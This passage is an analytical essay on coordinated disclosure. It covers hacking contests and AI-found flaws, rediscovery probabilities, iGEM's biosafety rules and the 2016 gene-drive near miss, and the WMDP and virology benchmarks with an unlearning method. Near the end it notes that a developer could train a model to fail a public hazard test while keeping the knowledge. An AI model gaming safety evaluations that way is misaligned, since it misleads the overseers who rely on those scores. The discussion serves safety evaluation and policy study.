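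The prize money is so small that the strongest teams must have other reasons to enter. Qihoo 360 won, and its security division used the victory to advertise its AI tools, much as makers of farm machinery used their medals. The company says AI contributed to about half of its vulnerability discoveries at the contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

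### The arithmetic of waiting

While the maker works on a repair, somebody else may find the same flaw. If others find it at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, the chance that at least one person does so within *d* years is

1 − e^(−*rd*)

For a wait of 90 days, *d* is 90/365, or about 0.25. The table assumes rates of 0.06, 0.2 and 2 per year, at which somebody else would find the flaw after an average of about 17 years, five years and six months, respectively.

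| Rate per year | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 15% | 39% | 63% |

At the two lower rates, a 90-day wait is fairly safe for a single flaw, but a contest uncovers many at once. For the 28 flaws from Berlin, the chance that somebody else finds at least one within 90 days is 34% at a rate of 0.06 and 75% at a rate of 0.2.

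Rediscovery does not always cause harm, because the second finder may also report the flaw. In 2017, Pwn2Own teams submitted flaws before the contest to spoil their rivals' entries. This made sense only if they expected their rivals to have found some of the same flaws. Rediscovery is therefore probably much more common in products that many experts examine, such as browsers, than in car chargers. The contest may make it more common still by showing everyone which products somebody has just broken into.

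Publishing a flaw before the repair is ready would usually be much worse. When attackers exploited a flaw in the first half of 2026, they did so within 48 hours of disclosure in 88% of cases, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, but it means that owners who take a week to install a repair may be too late.

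The same arithmetic applies to the iPhone case. At a rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, the attackers had only a 0.4% chance of finding the flaw independently in the week after the contest. Coincidence is therefore a weak explanation for attacks that began so soon, though occasional coincidences are to be expected across hundreds of contest flaws. A leak is more likely, but the calculation gives no indication of whether it came from the police, the organisers or Zhao's employer.

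When the state is told first, the length of the wait matters less than what the state does with the flaw. Suppose a ministry passes one flaw in four to its own hackers. That alone creates a 25% risk, compared with about 5% from rediscovery over 90 days at a rate of 0.2 a year. Shortening the wait to 30 days would barely reduce the 25% risk, because the hackers could have the exploit within days.

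### How AI changes the wait

AI has probably raised rediscovery rates, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Qihoo 360's security division said in early 2026 that its AI tools had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. Zhou later said that one tool had found 3,432, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. In May, Google reported what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find an unknown flaw and turn it into a weapon, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

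According to 360, an AI agent took only minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for eight years. If this is true, discovery rates estimated from past data may be far too low for flaws that AI can find easily. Groups that run similar models on the same software may also find the same flaws at about the same time. However, some of 360's claims are doubtful. It also claimed to have found a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. SecurityWeek treats this as a reason for scepticism, though several people could have found the same flaw independently.

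The risk of rediscovery depends on the rate of rediscovery multiplied by the wait. If AI raises the rate tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 a year, and makers cut the wait from 90 days to 30, the risk still rises from 4.8% to 15%. Makers would have to cut the wait to nine days to keep the risk at 4.8%. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI can write a patch in under an hour, but people still have to check it and owners have to install it. A browser maker might manage that in nine days, but a company with chargers in thousands of garages probably could not.

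A single waiting period for every product therefore makes less sense than it used to. Organisers could set shorter periods for makers who can update their products quickly. They could also ask contestants whether AI found the flaw, and give the maker less time if it did, because others with similar tools are likely to find it soon.

### Where the model fits AI and where it fails

Coordinated disclosure works well for AI when somebody can repair the system. If a contestant finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the company that runs it can change it for all users at once. Flaws in programs such as Ollama can be handled like any other software flaw. Open-weight models are harder to repair because the developer can release a safer version but cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

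Delaying publication works poorly for a general training method such as Muon, which has no owner who could repair it. The method would be as useful to someone intending harm after 90 days of secrecy as on the first day, unless somebody had used the time to build a defence, as in the Clear Speech example. Delay also does more harm, because a training method has many legitimate users who have to wait for it, whereas few people other than spies and police have a use for an unrepaired flaw.

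The rediscovery formula also fits training methods less well. Outside groups took about four months to rebuild AlphaFold 3 and five and a half to come close to AlphaFold 2. If the average is five months, the rate is 2.4 a year, which gives a 45% chance that somebody succeeds within 90 days. The formula assumes that success is as likely in the first week as in the twentieth. But a team needs months to write and train a large program, so the true chance is close to zero at first and then rises quickly. A short period of secrecy may therefore hold better for a large AI system than for a software flaw, though keeping the system secret for a year may be hopeless.

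Tools that find flaws automatically fall between these cases. There is no patch for the tool itself, but defenders who get it early, as in Project Glasswing, can fix the flaws it finds.

Choosing whom to tell first is also harder for a general AI method than for a software flaw. Pwn2Own can tell the software's maker, who has good reason to repair the flaw and little reason to exploit it. A general method has no such obvious recipient, and a government agency or group of companies that receives it early may want to use it for its own purposes.

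## Biology: a competition with safety rules and tests with withheld questions

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) applies most of its safety rules before students begin their experiments, because an engineered organism can escape from a laboratory before anyone has written a report. A hacking contest can decide who hears about a flaw after somebody has found it, but in biology that may be too late. iGEM's rules go much further than the AI Cyber Challenge's extra points for repairing flaws, and problems with them have emerged over nearly twenty years of use.

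iGEM began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students designed DNA to make cells blink, according to *Meeting report*. It is now a yearly contest in synthetic biology, which treats living things as something to design and build, much as engineers design circuits. Teams consist mostly of undergraduates. They plan in the spring, work in the laboratory over the summer and present their results in Paris in October, using a kit of standard genetic parts that iGEM supplies. Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, counts five teams in 2004 and 353 in 2019. More than 400 took part in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

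iGEM teams compete for medals and special awards. Whether or not it wins, each team has to describe its project on a public website, including its results and laboratory notes. The competition's more than 75,000 former participants also take what they learned into universities and companies. Because so much is shared, iGEM can do little to contain a dangerous method once a team has developed it.

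### Permission before work

iGEM sorts projects into three levels, as iGEM explained on its old safety page. It bans some activities outright, including experiments on people, the use of dangerous pathogens and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Others, such as work with animals, get close scrutiny. Most projects use only common organisms and parts from a permitted list, so they get a lighter review. Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, and the 2018 rules in iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* barred teams from the two highest groups and from the two most secure types of laboratory.

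A team that wants to use anything outside the permitted list must ask before acquiring it. In 2021, iGEM's *Safety Check-In* told teams to expect an answer to most requests within a few days. Every team also had to complete a safety form twice that year. According to iGEM's *Safety Forms*, the first version was due on 25 June and the final version, signed by the team's supervisor, was due on 1 October.

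*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* reports that certified safety professionals at an outside company review the projects, and a second company uses software to check them for hazardous parts. Serious concerns go to a volunteer committee of specialists and current and former regulators. Teams that don't meet the safety requirements face penalties up to disqualification and a report to their university. iGEM also includes safety in its medal requirements and gives a separate award for it.

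Reviewing hundreds of projects is relatively inexpensive. Open Philanthropy's *iGEM Synthetic Biology Safety and Security* (2016) describes a grant of $520,000, of which $450,000 was to pay one safety specialist for three years. Divided among the 353 teams of 2019, that salary of $150,000 a year comes to about $425 a team. This estimate excludes the cost of volunteers and outside companies.

### The gene drive of 2016

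An ordinary gene carried by one parent passes to about half of the offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so an engineered trait can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the organism. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but the effects of a mistake could cross borders and last for generations.

iGEM's safety committee discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. In 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota tried to build one in yeast, less than a year after researchers had published a demonstration. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, report that iGEM noticed only when the students arrived to present their work.

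The students had filled in the safety form and hidden nothing, and a certified professional had reviewed the form without raising a concern. The university's biosafety office had no rule about reporting gene drives and did not know about the project. iGEM screened projects for things like pathogens and invasive species, and the team's yeast was neither. The students had thought about the danger and designed a second drive to reverse the first. iGEM calls the project a near miss, although the students never got a complete drive to work and leading researchers did not consider the project dangerous.

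The committee drafted a policy during that year's final event and published it in February 2017. Teams may not work on gene drives without a special exception. To get one, they must show that the work is safe, follow published laboratory precautions, and discuss their plans with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator.

Six teams declared gene drive projects in the rule's first two years, three in 2017 and three in 2018. The committee found that none of them was building a gene drive. It clarified the definition for 2019, and as of early 2022 no team had declared a gene drive since.

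### Other misses and one catch

In 2018 a team tried to make a natural pest-control organism more effective against cockroaches. It designed a safeguard against the organism's spread but did not address whether the same methods could make a different organism more harmful. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports that iGEM regards this as another near miss and added new rules in 2019. As with gene drives, the rules came after the project. iGEM reviews its rules every year, so it can at least change them quickly.

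That same year, students at Bielefeld University in Germany planned to engineer bacteria to recover metals from old electronics, then realised themselves that somebody might use such bacteria to damage working devices. They switched to recovering metals from mine water. Checking the project against lists of pathogens and toxins would not have revealed this risk. Earlier teams at Bielefeld had worked on dual-use problems, which helped the students recognise this one.

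Few participants were so well prepared. The Bielefeld students surveyed iGEM members and received 249 responses from 63 teams. About 71% did not know the definition of "dual-use research of concern", the official term for research that others could easily misuse to do serious harm, and 60% did not know whom to ask about it. People who answer a survey on misuse are probably more interested in the subject than most, so awareness among all participants may have been even lower. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that many teams do not know the safety rules or do not follow them. For this reason, iGEM also checks teams' websites and holds workshops, where staff may learn of something missing from a form.

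Experts also disagree about what counts as risky. Greene and colleagues asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to rate four past iGEM projects on a five-point scale of risk. For some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points. The experts' estimates of the share of synthetic biology research that could be seriously misused ranged from 3% to 100%. Each project had only 8 to 11 expert ratings. The researchers had deliberately chosen projects that raised some concern, so experts would probably agree more about ordinary ones. The experts also rated the projects alone, whereas committees can discuss a case.

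Tessa Alexanian, who reviewed projects for iGEM, described the same difficulty in Hear This Idea's *Tessa Alexanian and Janvi Ahuja on Synthethic Biology and GCBRs*. Countries regulate the same material differently, and she wished for a standard risk assessment method that reviewers could simply apply. Gillum, a member of the safety committee, wrote that reviewing the forms was becoming more complex and needed more professionals.

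More reviewers would help if they missed different things. If half of all qualified reviewers would stop a certain project, one reviewer would let it through half the time, but three working independently would all let it through only one time in eight. In 2016, however, the outside reviewer, the university and iGEM's screening all missed the gene drive, largely because none of them was looking for one.

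### Lower risk or better records?

The share of iGEM teams with a safety section on their website rose from 16% in 2008 to 100% in 2011, according to a timeline by iGEM, but teams could have written those sections without changing their experiments. In 2013, 90% of teams reported using host organisms from the lowest risk group, and the rest used the next lowest. That is reassuring, but students might have chosen the same organisms without any rules, because those organisms are cheap and easy to grow.

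The absence of gene drives after 2016 is better evidence of an effect. If the competition would otherwise have attracted one such project every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in the five contests from 2017 to 2021 would be e^(−2.5), or about 8%. But nobody knows the true rate, and a team could have built a gene drive without declaring it. Millett and colleagues suggest that the extra paperwork may have discouraged students. This would lower the risk within iGEM, though a determined student could do the same work elsewhere with less supervision.

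iGEM probably lowers risk most through its outright bans and the duty to ask before acquiring anything unusual. Both apply before the work starts, and neither requires a reviewer to recognise a new kind of danger. The forms do less, because they depend on students knowing what to report.

### Two tests of dangerous knowledge

An iGEM team can change its plans before it starts work, but a general AI model picks up virology from textbooks and papers in its training data even if its developer never planned to teach it the subject. Developers therefore need a way to test afterwards what the model has learned.

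The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public test of this kind. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and removed the sensitive ones before publishing the rest. The published questions are proxies that cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, on the reasoning that a model that does badly on them probably also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

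The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and its makers restrict access to the questions. Contest organisers usually hide a test set for fairness, but this test also raises concerns about misuse. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, says that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The restriction may therefore do more to keep the questions out of training data than to keep dangerous facts from readers.

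The WMDP figures below come from *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), and those for the virology test come from the Beam report.

| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry | 279, of which 172 need images |
| Who can see them | Anyone | People with the makers' permission |
| Score for comparison | 25% from guessing | 21.1% by experts, on the questions without images |

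The experts did not do worse than chance, because answers on the virology test are harder to guess. A question typically lists several statements, and an answer is marked right only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess is right one time in 32.

AI models had already passed the human baseline by April 2025, when the test's makers introduced it and reported that OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, twice as much as virologists answering questions in their own fields. In November 2026 the Beam report placed its model among the highest-performing on the test. It also cautioned that the test measures knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to cause harm. An expert who knows why an experiment failed still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

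### A target to train toward

A public test of a harmful skill can spread that skill in the same ways as any other benchmark. Developers see a score and try to raise it. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, training on the site's conversations doubled a model's success on questions of the same kind. Someone with bad intentions could also use public scores to choose a model.

Few companies would want to advertise a high score on a test named after weapons of mass destruction. A high score on the virology test is also a warning, but companies can use it as a selling point because honest researchers want help with failed experiments. Even so, the test probably does little to speed up progress. Models were already learning biology from the scientific literature, just as they became good at finding software flaws because companies wanted them to write code. Nobody has measured either test's effect.

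The main reply is that safeguards need measurement. A company may promise to add protections once a model can give expert help with dangerous work, but without a test it cannot tell when the model can do so or whether the protections have worked.

WMDP can also guide the removal of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Li and colleagues trained a model further so as to make this total as small as possible:

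|*h*(hazardous text) − *c*|² + α × |*h*(ordinary text) − *h*₀(ordinary text)|²

where *h* is the activity inside the model when it reads a text, *h*₀ is the activity before the change, *c* is a fixed random pattern and α is a weight. The first part scrambles the model's response to hazardous text. The second keeps its response to everything else the same.

On Zephyr, a small open-weight model, this cut the biology score from about 64% to about 31%. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so the fall corresponds to a drop in *k* from 52% to 8%. The score on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, fell by only about one point, but that average can hide damage to useful science. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if all counted equally, a 30-point loss in one would lower the average by about half a point.

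Removal is also a limited safeguard for open-weight models, because Li and colleagues found that further training can bring the knowledge back. *Distinguishable Deletion*, published in May 2026, still uses WMDP and the same Zephyr model to test its own removal method. This makes the two methods easy to compare, but a small model from 2023 is a poor guide to how well removal works on a frontier model.

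### What withholding costs

A developer can also train a model to do badly on a public test. Suppose a company removes the answers to WMDP's biology questions and little else. The model's score falls to 25%, but it might still get 60% on new questions about the same topics. A test the company has never seen would reveal this. Public questions are therefore more useful for developing methods of removing knowledge, and withheld ones for checking whether a particular model is safe.

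Withholding a test deprives fewer people than withholding AlphaFold 3's code did, since nobody needs the questions to do biology. But outsiders who want to check the results cannot look for mistakes in the answers, judge whether the questions are relevant to misuse, or repeat a developer's run with different instructions to the model. If 6 of the 107 virology questions without images had the wrong official answer, a perfect model would score 94%, and few people could find out why.

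A set this small also makes rankings uncertain. If a model's true success rate is 50%, luck alone will typically move its score on 107 questions by about five percentage points. The Beam report warns that its results apply only to the questions without images. A reader who wants to compare the model with a rival on the full test has to rely on somebody with access to it.

An independent organisation could hold the questions and test every developer's models in the same way. It could publish which numbered questions each model got right, without their text, so that statisticians could check the comparisons. A few outside virologists could inspect the questions and answers in confidence. If the test ran on a developer's own servers, as happens with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, the developer would still see the questions, so the organisation would have to keep writing new ones.
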